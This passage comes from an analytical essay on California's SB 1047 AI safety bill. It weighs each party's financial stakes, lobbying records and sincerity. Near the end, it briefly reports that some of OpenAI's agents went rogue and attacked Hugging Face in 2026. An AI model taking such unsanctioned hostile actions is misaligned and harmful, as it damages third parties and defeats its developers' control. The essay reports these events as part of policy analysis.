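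The most important omission for Newsom's case is the value of waiting to learn. Suppose the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is either 1 percent or 0.01 percent, and both seem equally likely. The law still costs $10 million and cuts the risk by a tenth, so it gains a net $90 million a year if the risk is high and loses $9 million a year if the risk is low. Suppose also that researchers will know which is true after one year. The choices compare as follows over ten years, ignoring interest.

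| Choice | Net benefit if the risk is high | Net benefit if the risk is low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a permanent law now | $900 million | −$90 million | $405 million |
| Wait a year, then pass the law only if the risk is high | $810 million | $0 | $405 million |
| Pass the law now and repeal it after a year if the risk is low | $900 million | −$9 million | $445.5 million |

With these numbers, waiting is exactly as good as a permanent law, and a law the legislature can repeal is better than both. Waiting becomes a better option if the law does damage that repeal cannot undo, such as causing developers to move away or abandon open projects. It becomes a worse one if researchers need five years instead of one, or if they cannot learn much until a law makes developers share what they know.

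## What each side stood to gain or lose

SB 1047 would have directly regulated only the handful of companies able to spend more than $100 million on training one model. Many more people owned shares in those companies, built products on their models or competed with them. Supporters had stakes too, and two of the companies that spoke well of the bill would probably have had to comply with it.

### Investors

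In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz described itself as a leading investor in startups and open-source AI. The firm said it had over $35 billion in committed capital, meaning money its investors had promised, and that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers.

A venture firm makes most of its profit when the companies it partly owns go public or are sold, so it loses when their price falls. The bill could have directly lowered the price of any of those companies that trained a covered model. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that a16z and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, and that a16z had also invested in Elon Musk's xAI in May 2024. Most of a16z's AI companies were too small to have duties under the bill. They could still have been hurt if the bill had led developers to release fewer open-weight models,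 which a16z said startups relied on because they were cheaper and easier to get.

Even a slight effect on the value of a16z's AI holdings would have mattered. If the holdings were worth $5 billion (an assumed figure), a 1 percent fall would have cost its funds $50 million.

Y Combinator takes a small share in each startup it funds, and hardly any of those startups could have afforded a covered model, so apart from its stake in OpenAI, its exposure to the bill was indirect. Transformer noted that both firms presented themselves as defenders of "the little guy" and the bill as a way for the market leaders to keep out competitors. Their shares in OpenAI also gave them an interest in the success of a market leader.

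The National Venture Capital Association, which represents hundreds of venture firms and the companies they fund, asked Newsom to veto the bill in a letter on 12 September. NVCA (2024) wrote that venture funds usually last 10 to 15 years and that investors often sit on the boards of their companies. A fund that started in 2024 could still own AI companies in the late 2030s, so its managers had reason to care about the bill's threshold even though few developers could reach it at the time.

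### Companies that train models

Meta makes most of its money from advertising and gives Llama away, but it benefits when outside developers build tools around Llama instead of a competitor's model. By August 2024, people had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Meta had trained the largest version with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the next generation could have crossed the bill's threshold. The bill would then have required Meta to consider how strangers might modify the model, even though Meta could not withdraw it after release.

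Google would have faced duties both as the developer of the Gemini models and as a cloud provider that rents out enough computing power to fall under the bill's rules for large clusters. Amazon and Microsoft would have fallen under the same cluster rules. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest outside investor, and Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic. Google warned lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the least favourable places in the world to develop AI.

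OpenAI was the clearest case of a company the bill would have regulated. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) gave OpenAI's unfinished GPT-5 as an example of a model the bill would cover, although nobody outside the company knew how much computing power it would use.

The whistleblower rules would also have affected OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from the company's governance research team that year. He told the news site CalMatters, in the article The Markup published, that he had witnessed a safety violation in 2022, when Microsoft gave an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He thought SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it. Vox had reported that OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or lose stock options worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI said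 it had since dropped those terms. Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote long letters to lawmakers about the bill, but according to The Markup they said little about its whistleblower protections.

### Academic critics

Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that World Labs, the AI startup Fei-Fei Li founded, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, reprinted a complaint that Li's article in *Fortune* did not mention the company. To cross the bill's cost threshold, World Labs would have had to spend over 40 percent of the $230 million on computing power for a single model, so it was unlikely to have duties under the bill soon. But Andreessen Horowitz had a much broader interest in the outcome, and World Labs might have built on other developers'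 models.

Several other academic critics had commercial ties. Andrew Ng ran an AI investment fund and had joined Amazon's board in April 2024. Yann LeCun taught at New York University but also worked for Meta. Ion Stoica, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had co-founded Databricks, which sells data and AI software. The Markup reported his prediction that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Kenneth Stanley had left his university for industry, where he led a team at OpenAI before starting his own company.

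Opponents also relied on academics who had no publicly known stake in a company the bill might have covered. Melanie Mitchell, whom Ng credited with his point about speculative risks, was one. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who led the study that Lofgren cited, were doctoral students. None of the three was a leader of the campaign against the bill. Academics could also have a professional interest without a financial one, since many study open-weight models that their universities could not afford to train.

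### What the lobbying disclosures show

Organisations that hire lobbyists in California must report their total spending every quarter and list the bills they worked on. They do not have to report how much they spent on each bill (CalMatters, 2024). Most list a bill's number without giving their position on it.

*SB 892* (2024), an entry in the online state politics guide California Target Book, reproduces lobbying filings that mention SB 892, a bill on the government's purchase of automated systems. Many of the organisations that filed them also lobbied on SB 1047, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. The guide's entry on a privacy bill, *AB 1008* (2024), adds the Association of National Advertisers and the California Land Title Association, which unusually stated that it opposed SB 1047. Some of the organisations listed may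 have supported SB 1047, since the filings also include TechEquity, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation of the technology industry. Neither entry lists everyone who lobbied on SB 1047, because each covers only organisations that also mentioned the entry's own bill.

The filings also show payments to outside lobbying firms. Each of these payments covered SB 1047 and other bills:

| Client | Lobbying firm | Period in 2024 | Fee | Bills listed |
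|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Fernandez Jensen Kimmelshue | January–March | $48,000 | 24 |
| Amazon | Pinnacle Advocacy | July–September | $34,500 | 6 |
| Chamber of Progress | Leah Barros | January–March | $30,000 | 13 |
| IBM | Kahn, Soares & Conway | July–September | $28,000 | 3 |
| California Chamber of Commerce | California Advisors | July–September | $15,000 | 5 |

Each fee is the most the client could have paid that firm for work on SB 1047 in those three months. An even split would assign $2,000 of Meta's $48,000 to SB 1047, but the firm may have spent most of its time on the bill or almost none. IBM's filing is the most informative because its lobbyists approached the legislature about three bills but listed only SB 1047 for the Governor's office.

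Google reported the largest total, more than $10.7 million for July to September, which CalMatters called the biggest quarterly lobbying expense in a decade. It was also Google's record in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). The total may include spending on issues other than SB 1047, since Route Fifty (2026) wrote that Google had spent $10 million that year to defeat both AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism.

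But very little of this money can have gone towards fighting SB 1047. Google gave $7 million of its total to the Computer & Communications Industry Association and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. Those two groups spent $9.7 million on media consulting and ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. Google's other lobbying in the quarter came to about $1 million, and SB 1047 was only one of its subjects.

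Amazon spent more than $918,000 in the same quarter, its highest total on record, and Meta spent nearly $366,000, according to LAist. These totals also cover lobbying on every subject. Meta's total was less than 0.4 percent of the cost of the cheapest model that SB 1047 could have covered. Lobbying a state legislature costs so little compared with training a frontier model that a company's lobbying spending is a poor measure of how much it had at stake.

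OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in the spring of 2024. KQED reported the hire in a story about a different bill OpenAI had lobbied on, which concerned discrimination by AI systems, so SB 1047 may have been only part of the reason.

### How opponents campaigned

Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. On the site, the firm claimed that the bill would let China take the lead in AI. Y Combinator circulated a letter opposing the bill, which more than 130 startup founders signed. It also gave Wiener a chance to answer his critics at an event, where he said he was open to removing the proposed Frontier Model Division.

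Trade associations let companies oppose the bill without signing every letter themselves. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic had all either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a group that did. Google, Apple and Amazon helped fund the Chamber of Progress, according to Tech Policy Press. Transformer acknowledged that membership does not prove a company agreed with its association. Anthropic, for example, later came close to endorsing the bill.

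A Senate analysis cited by Pluribus News listed more than three times as many opponents as supporters. The tally is a poor measure of independent opposition because one company could appear under its own name and also fund several associations on the list.

The campaign also reached members of Congress, who had no vote on the bill but could pressure Newsom as fellow Democrats. Li's article played a large part in this. The letter from House Democrats cited it prominently, and Pelosi called Li California's top AI academic in her statement. Astral Codex Ten reprinted a complaint that neither the letter nor Pelosi's statement mentioned World Labs.

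Both sides used polls. Transformer cited surveys in which 77 percent of Californians supported the bill, while Astral Codex Ten accused opponents of publishing a poll with a loaded question. People from both camps then agreed on neutral wording for another poll, which found that Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25. That result deserves the most trust, although few voters probably knew the bill in detail.

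Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator continued to campaign together after the veto. They led a new coalition, the American Innovators Network, which advertised against a California bill on AI companions for children and spent more than $50,000 in three months. Andreessen Horowitz also helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that started with at least $100 million, according to *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge* by The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies. Other donors included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investor Ron Conway.

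### The politicians

Conway had also helped Newsom in 2021, when the governor's opponents forced a recall vote. He gave $200,000 to the campaign against the recall and helped organise support from technology companies. Astral Codex Ten, which relied partly on anonymous supporters of SB 1047, reported that Conway had apparently lobbied against the bill. Its author admitted that he did not fully understand why, since Conway had no more invested in AI than many others did. Conway made the donation almost three years before the bill was introduced, and nothing on record connects it with the veto.

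Newsom also had a more ordinary political interest. He noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and NVCA had warned him that the bill would drive away investment and reduce the state's revenue.

On 13 September, Google contributed to the campaigns of 40 elected officials, LAist reported. Both houses had already passed SB 1047, so the money could not have changed those votes, though lawmakers often expect a regular donor to give again.

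Astral Codex Ten suggested two possible interests for Nancy Pelosi, which it presented as conspiratorial explanations. Her investments were weighted towards AI, and unnamed insiders said she wanted her daughter Christine, rather than Wiener, to succeed her in Congress. The blog's "boring" explanation was that Pelosi represented San Francisco and had many friends and donors who invested in technology.

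Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna represented parts of Silicon Valley, where technology companies employed many of their voters. Wiener also had technology workers among his constituents, since OpenAI and Anthropic were based in San Francisco.

### The bill's sponsors and other supporters

Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells security tools for AI systems. Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024, while the bill still required outside audits. Three days later, Pirate Wires (2024), an online publication hostile to the bill, reported that the company seemed well placed to supply the data auditors would need.

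Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it took no position on the bill, did not design its products for the audits and would not become an auditing company. It announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an adviser without pay or shares. Astral Codex Ten put the value of the stake at about $20 million. Fortune (2024) also reported the criticism and his promise to divest. Hendrycks had a potential conflict while he held the shares, because a law that requires audits creates demand for tools that help with them, whatever a company plans to sell at first.

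Hendrycks also advised xAI on safety. He told Time that he held no shares in the company and accepted a salary of $1 a year.

The Center for AI Safety had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely tied to effective altruism, according to Pirate Wires. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a threat to human survival. Goldman reported that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded other groups that backed the bill. A nonprofit's staff depend on donors who share its concerns, and a successful bill can bring it influence and more donations.

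Some of these donors had also invested in Anthropic, which the bill would probably have regulated. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune supported Open Philanthropy, took part in the same round.

The other two sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had no known commercial stake. According to Astral Codex Ten, the idea for CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, came from Economic Security California Action, so the bill gave that group something it wanted for other reasons. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also supported the bill. AI imitations of its members' voices and faces could threaten their livelihoods, but SB 1047 did not regulate those imitations.

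Musk endorsed the bill in late August, calling the decision a "tough call". His company xAI was building models large enough that it would probably have had to comply. He was also suing OpenAI, which he co-founded, but the bill would have imposed the same duties on both companies.

Some supporters had a financial reason to keep quiet. Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, so those who signed the September letter to Newsom may have been asking for a law that would reduce their own wealth.

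### Whether Anthropic stood to gain

Critics of AI regulation often warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Goldman named Anthropic as one of the developers that people suspected might benefit from regulation at their competitors' expense.

SB 1047 could have helped Anthropic in at least two ways. The company already had a written safety policy, so it would have had less new work to do than a competitor without one. It also charged for access to closed models, while Meta gave away open-weight models, for which complying with the bill was harder. If Meta had stopped releasing its best models, some of their users might have become Anthropic's customers.

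But the bill would have done little to protect Anthropic from small competitors, because it exempted models below the $100 million threshold. Anthropic's largest competitors could also have paid for compliance more easily than it could. A $5 million safety programme would have added 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.5 percent to that of a $1 billion model. Google and Meta had far more money than Anthropic in 2024 and could spread such costs over much larger businesses.

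Anthropic's conduct only partly fits the charge. Dario Amodei said in June that regulation of this kind was premature, and in July the company asked for amendments that eased the bill's requirements for every developer, including its competitors. There is even less evidence for the broader claim that the market leaders wanted the bill as a barrier to competition. The Nation (2024) reported that no major AI company supported the bill in mid-August.

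### Stakes and positions compared

The positions below are those that each party held at the end of the campaign.

| Party | Stake | Position | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Holdings in nearly 100 AI developers, and shares in OpenAI | Opposed | The bill would burden startups and open-source AI for little benefit |
| Y Combinator | Shares in many startups and in OpenAI | Opposed | Legal risks would drive developers out of California |
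| Meta | Llama, whose next version might have been covered | Opposed | Developers could not meet standards that did not exist |
| Google | Gemini models and a cloud business | Opposed | California would become a bad place to develop AI |
| OpenAI | Probably a covered developer | Opposed | The federal government should handle these risks |
| Fei-Fei Li | World Labs, with a16z among its investors | Opposed | The bill would harm academic and open-source AI |
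| Andrew Ng | An AI investment fund and a seat on Amazon's board | Opposed | Lawmakers should regulate uses, not models |
| Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna | Technology companies and their staff as constituents | Opposed | The science of AI safety was too immature |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Parent group funded by donors; Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan until July | Sponsor | Voluntary safety tests should become law |
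| Encode Justice | No known commercial stake | Sponsor | AI companies should answer for their products as other companies do |
| Economic Security California Action | No known commercial stake; proposed CalCompute | Sponsor | The public should share in the benefits of AI |
| Elon Musk | xAI, probably a covered developer | Supported | The state should regulate AI like other risky technologies |
| Anthropic | Probably a covered developer; sells access to closed models | No formal endorsement | The amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs |

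## Honest doubt or commercial interest

A person who stands to lose money from a bill can still have good reasons to oppose it. The opponents of SB 1047 could have written the same letters from at least four different states of mind:

- Honest doubt: they found the evidence of danger weak and would have changed their minds if it had become stronger.
- Motivated reasoning: they sincerely doubted the danger, but mainly because believing in it would have been costly for them.
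- Strategic doubt: they expressed doubts that they did not hold.
- Opposition to the remedy alone: they accepted the danger but thought the bill was the wrong response, for instance because they wanted a federal law.

Motivated reasoning and strategic doubt are both forms of interested doubt, but only strategic doubt is dishonest. In 1995 the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with two colleagues, published an experiment showing how easily people fall into motivated reasoning. They gave students the file of a lawsuit over a traffic accident and asked them to predict what the judge would award. Students who played the injured motorcyclist predicted a much higher award than those who played the driver, even though the researchers paid for accurate guesses. The gap was much smaller when students learned their role only after reading the file, but AI investors already have a financial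 stake when they start reading about the risks.

### When a stake should lower trust

Anyone can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it. For example, Jaikumar Ramaswamy of a16z said that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and he was right regardless of his firm's investments.

Testimony requires the listener to rely on the speaker. Jason Kwon of OpenAI wrote that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, but he gave no figures, so lawmakers had to decide how much to trust him.

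Suppose a lawmaker thinks a bill is equally likely to be harmful or useful. A neutral expert would object to it 90 percent of the time if it were harmful and 30 percent of the time if it were useful, so the expert's objection should raise the lawmaker's probability that the bill is harmful from 50 to 75 percent. An investor with money at stake might object 90 percent of the time if the bill were harmful and 80 percent if it were useful, so the investor's objection should raise that probability only to 53 percent.

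The investor's statement is therefore weak evidence, but it does not count in the bill's favour. Testimony against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than a neutral opinion. If a company would support a law regulating it 30 percent of the time when the law is useful and 5 percent when it is harmful, its support raises the probability that the law is useful from 50 to 86 percent.

Speakers with a stake in a bill can also mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing which true facts to mention. A lawmaker who has checked these speakers' arguments still needs to ask someone else what they left out.

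### The tobacco papers

Critics of the AI industry often compare it to the tobacco industry, whose own records proved that it had expressed doubts it did not hold. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the phrase "doubt is our product". In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical research for the company and reported that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 R.J. Reynolds and other cigarette makers announced in newspapers across the United States that there was no proof of such a link. Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive, but its chief executive told Congress in 1994 that he believed it was not.

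Leaks and lawsuits made these papers public in the 1990s, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. The papers were strong evidence because they recorded what particular people knew before their companies said the opposite.

Critics of the campaign against SB 1047 have relied mostly on public letters, lobbying records and former employees' accounts. Such sources can show that a company contradicted itself, but they seldom reveal what its executives believed. To prove that a16z's doubt was strategic, for example, a critic would need something like a 2024 email in which a partner said he expected AI models to help terrorists. The tobacco industry's most damaging internal documents came out about 40 years after its first denials, so if AI companies or their investors have similar records, the public may not see them for a long time.

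The comparison also fits OpenAI badly because cigarette makers hid what they knew, while OpenAI published many of its test results and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke openly about catastrophe. The charge against OpenAI is that it acknowledged the danger and then resisted a bill meant to address it, which people can investigate using public statements.

### Five tests, and who broke the pattern

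Without internal records, outsiders can ask five questions about each opponent:

1. Did they say the same thing elsewhere, to other audiences or before the bill existed?
2. Did they hold their own predictions to the standard of evidence that they set for others?
3. Did they correct their errors?
4. Did positions follow stakes across all the parties, and who broke the pattern?
5. Did they change their position when the evidence changed?

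None of these tests is conclusive. A biased person can be consistent for decades, and a company may change its position because public opinion has changed.

Positions on SB 1047 mostly matched commercial interests. The venture firms and most of the large developers had something to lose from the bill, and they opposed it. But Elon Musk supported it, Anthropic nearly did, and some employees of AI companies asked Newsom to sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic both sold access to closed models, and the bill would probably have regulated both, yet they reached different conclusions about it.

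Other doubters, such as Melanie Mitchell and Sayash Kapoor, had no known stake. Lovely fiercely attacked a16z's campaign in *Lies and deception*, but named the writers Timothy Lee and Dean Ball as critics who argued in good faith. Lee was already sceptical of regulation in May 2023, when OpenAI, the best-known AI company, was asking for it. His article in Understanding AI, *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, argued against Altman's plan to license AI models.

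People's positions on the bill were therefore related to their stakes in it, but only loosely. The link also does not show whether the stake or the position came first, since people who think AI is safe are more willing to invest in it, and people who fear it are more likely to work for a nonprofit that campaigns for safety rules.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed regulation that was in one respect stricter than SB 1047. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, written for a hearing on 16 May, Altman (2023) said that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. He also wanted developers to test such models before release, with outside help, and publish the results. At the hearing he proposed a new agency to issue the licences, according to Quartz's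 *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*. "My worst fear is we cause significant harm to the world," he told the senators.

SB 1047 never required developers to get a licence, which is permission given in advance. Altman asked only that the government consider licensing and registration, the milder of the two.

Two weeks later, Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, later reminded him of that remark in a letter asking how OpenAI protected whistleblowers.

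OpenAI defends its August 2024 letter by saying that it had always wanted federal rules. Altman's Senate testimony supports this, because he addressed his proposals to the US government, although he was unlikely to propose a California law in that setting.

The federal measures that Kwon offered as alternatives are harder to defend. OpenAI said it had endorsed three bills in Congress. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, another would have widened access to research resources, and the third was about AI education. None would have required developers to test their models or adopt safeguards. Kwon also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government but did not forbid them to release a dangerous model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

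Two former employees accused OpenAI of bad faith the day after Kwon's letter. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, gave Newsom and the leaders of the legislature four reasons:

- Existing and proposed federal measures neither protected whistleblowers nor stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI knew this.
- Congress had made clear that it would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and if it ever did, it could override California's law.
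- OpenAI had already promised the White House and the Seoul summit that it would do most of what the bill required.
- OpenAI had also warned that it might leave Europe because of the EU's AI Act, and had stayed.

Their point about federal law was correct for the bills that Kwon listed. Altman's support for regulation was weaker when a legislature was considering a detailed text. In May 2023, about a week after his Senate testimony, he said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the proposed AI Act, and within days he said it had no plans to leave.

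The claim that OpenAI "knows as much" about the weakness of federal measures is less well supported, because Saunders and Kokotajlo offered no document or conversation as evidence. They were not neutral, having resigned after losing trust in the company, but they had no obvious financial reason to attack it. OpenAI's former exit agreements had also given departing staff a strong reason to keep quiet. Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built", as many opponents of the bill were arguing.

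Wiener's reply was partly unfair. He said that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" and had accepted its core provisions as "reasonable and implementable", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Kwon had objected to state agencies overseeing protocols on weapons risks, and he never called the bill implementable, but he found no fault with the safety duties. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the matter, but pointed out that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress.

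### OpenAI since the veto

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) again asked California to defer to others, this time by treating a frontier developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice for AI. OpenAI said it had already signed the EU code and committed to working with the federal agency on tests, so under its proposal it would have counted as compliant with California's rules almost immediately.

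Fortune (2025) reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode (formerly Encode Justice) accused OpenAI of trying to weaken the bill. Calvin also said that a sheriff's deputy brought an OpenAI subpoena for his private communications about SB 53 to his home. In *OpenAI #15*, thezvi reprinted his account and reported that Kwon had stood by the company's conduct. The subpoena shows that OpenAI was willing to put pressure on a small opponent, but it has no bearing on whether the company's arguments about state law were sincere.

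By July 2026 OpenAI had become friendlier to state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, praised California, New York and Illinois for building a common standard that Congress could adopt. He wanted federal rules to include independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, all of which had been in SB 1047. He still thought states should not have to manage major national security risks. This had been Kwon's main objection in 2024.

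OpenAI asked California for more regulation a month after it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told him that such rules could give OpenAI a regulatory "moat", because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for compliance. Kimura added that the rules might still be necessary. The revenue condition in SB 53 limits this advantage, because it exempts small developers from most of the duties.

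On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that the call came after some of the company's own agents had gone rogue. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, proposed rules based on a model's capabilities and shared standards for when development should slow down or stop. He also endorsed four California bills that were then awaiting Newsom's decision:

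| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments and audits for companion chatbots that children use |
| AB 1864 | Require companies that make synthetic DNA, and the machines that produce it, to follow federal screening standards |

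Lehane wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. AB 1864 departs slightly from the company's 2024 position because it gives a state a role in preventing biological attacks, although the standards are federal.

He was less open about the past. He listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported" but did not mention that the company had lobbied against it in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

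The political spending of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also fits poorly with the company's new position. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that he and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reported that the group's Democratic arm spent millions against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Lehane counts that act among the laws OpenAI has supported. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money as private individuals, and the New York Times reported that they had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million.

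There is strong evidence that OpenAI acknowledged the risks SB 1047 was meant to address but opposed the bill. There is moderate evidence that self-interest shaped its preference for federal law, because that preference placed no burden on the company in 2024. Congress was not about to pass binding rules, and OpenAI did not name any it wanted passed.

In OpenAI's favour, Lehane repeated Kwon's national security argument two years later, and the company now asks Congress for duties that could slow its own work. If federalism had been only an excuse, OpenAI could have kept praising voluntary commitments. But several states had passed laws by 2026, and one national law would be easier for the company to follow than many different state laws.

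### Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator

Andreessen Horowitz's doubts predate SB 1047, so the firm did not invent them to defeat the bill. In June 2023, eight months before Wiener introduced it, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen published a long manifesto that dismissed fears about AI as an "irrational" moral panic (Fortune, 2023). *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. In June 2026, Andreessen was still arguing that many common fears about technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity, according to the summary of the interview *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026).

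This consistency makes strategic doubt less likely. It cannot separate honest doubt from motivated reasoning, because the firm was investing in technology throughout.

The firm did much worse at applying its own standard of evidence. After the veto, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, argued in *a16z partner Martin Casado* (Casado, 2024) that lawmakers should regulate AI in new ways only after thorough research on its marginal risk. He gave a fair example of a false alarm. Many people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and much more powerful models had since had little effect on security threats. But he also wrote that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", citing how well it drives cars and diagnoses patients. Those successes have no bearing on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

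Casado also changed the meaning of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues had counted any added risk, but Casado defined the term as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change in policy. Under his definition, a model that made a familiar kind of attack ten times as likely might add no marginal risk.

The firm has a mixed record of correcting errors. In November 2023 it told President Biden that researchers had "resolved" the black-box problem, the inability to fully explain how an AI model arrives at its output. According to Lovely, a specialist at Google DeepMind called this "massively against the scientific consensus". Casado later retracted the claim but left it pinned to the top of his Twitter page. Lovely calls the claim a lie, but the retraction fits a careless mistake at least as well. His article also lists as misleading a16z's accurate statement that the bill would create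 criminal liability in some cases.

"I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," Casado told Brice in December 2024, adding that he should be a voice in the debate but should not drive it. But his firm and its two founders together gave $50 million to the political group Leading the Future, according to Reuters. A nonprofit affiliated with the group runs ads for a national standard in place of state rules.

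The evidence changed considerably in the second half of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a series of attempts by suspected state-backed groups, criminals and political actors to use its models to develop biological weapons, The New Republic reported. Andreessen's interview came before these events, so it cannot show whether they affected his views. Leading the Future now says it wants a "strong, responsible" national framework, but it still funds candidates who campaign against "heavy-handed" regulation.

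Motivated reasoning best explains a16z's conduct, and the evidence for it is moderately strong. A harsher critic could argue that the firm knew it was misdescribing the bill. It had claimed that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" to cause harm, although the bill explicitly did not require certainty. Ramaswamy quoted that part of the bill in August, so the firm's lawyers had certainly read it by then. However, the 2025 laboratory trial, in which models gave novices little help, may be a sign that some of the firm's doubts were reasonable.

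Y Combinator argued in its letter that responsibility for misuse should lie "with those who abuse these tools", according to Silicon Republic. People can believe this and still think the danger is real, so the firm may have opposed only the remedy. Its false claim about jail suggests that it was at least careless, because it asked startup founders to sign a letter that a lawyer could easily have corrected. But this is weak evidence that commercial interest drove its doubts, since the bill did mention perjury and a hurried reader could have misunderstood the clause.

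### Meta

Meta's official position was that it shared Wiener's goal but that the standards for testing did not exist. Independent experts agreed that the standards were missing, so Meta could have made this argument without a commercial motive.

Four weeks after Rob Sherman sent Meta's letter, however, the company released its largest Llama 3.1 model with a paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, that reported uplift tests. In one, 62 internal volunteers attempted hacking exercises with and without the model. In another, pairs of people planned fictitious chemical or biological attacks. Meta found no significant uplift in either test. Sherman could still say that nobody had agreed on a benchmark, but Meta evidently thought such tests were good enough to support its case for releasing a model whose weights it could not recall.

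Yann LeCun went further than his employer, Meta, and disputed the danger itself. He thought large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and in May 2024 he publicly advised students not to work on them, while Meta was spending heavily on them. An employee who only wanted to please the company would have praised its main AI product, so this is good evidence that LeCun's doubt was sincere. However, later progress in cyberattacks went against his forecast.

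Meta has continued to prefer promises to legal duties. NDTV Profit lists Meta among the signatories of the White House safety accord of September 2026, which Reuters describes as voluntary. The accord commits companies to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways. SB 1047 would have required annual audits by law.

Meta most likely objected sincerely to the remedy and stressed the objection that suited its business. The evidence for this is only moderate, because Sherman's letter and LeCun's remarks do not show what the executives who decided Meta's policy believed about the danger. The best argument for a less charitable view is that Meta treated its own tests as informative when it wanted to release a model, but treated the science as too immature when a state wanted to require tests.

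### Fei-Fei Li and other academics

Li never called the danger speculative, so the question in her case is whether she honestly opposed the bill. She was wrong about the kill switch. Her article also did not mention her connection to a16z, so readers could not take it into account. That omission should lower trust in her prediction that the bill would harm academic research, for which she gave little evidence.

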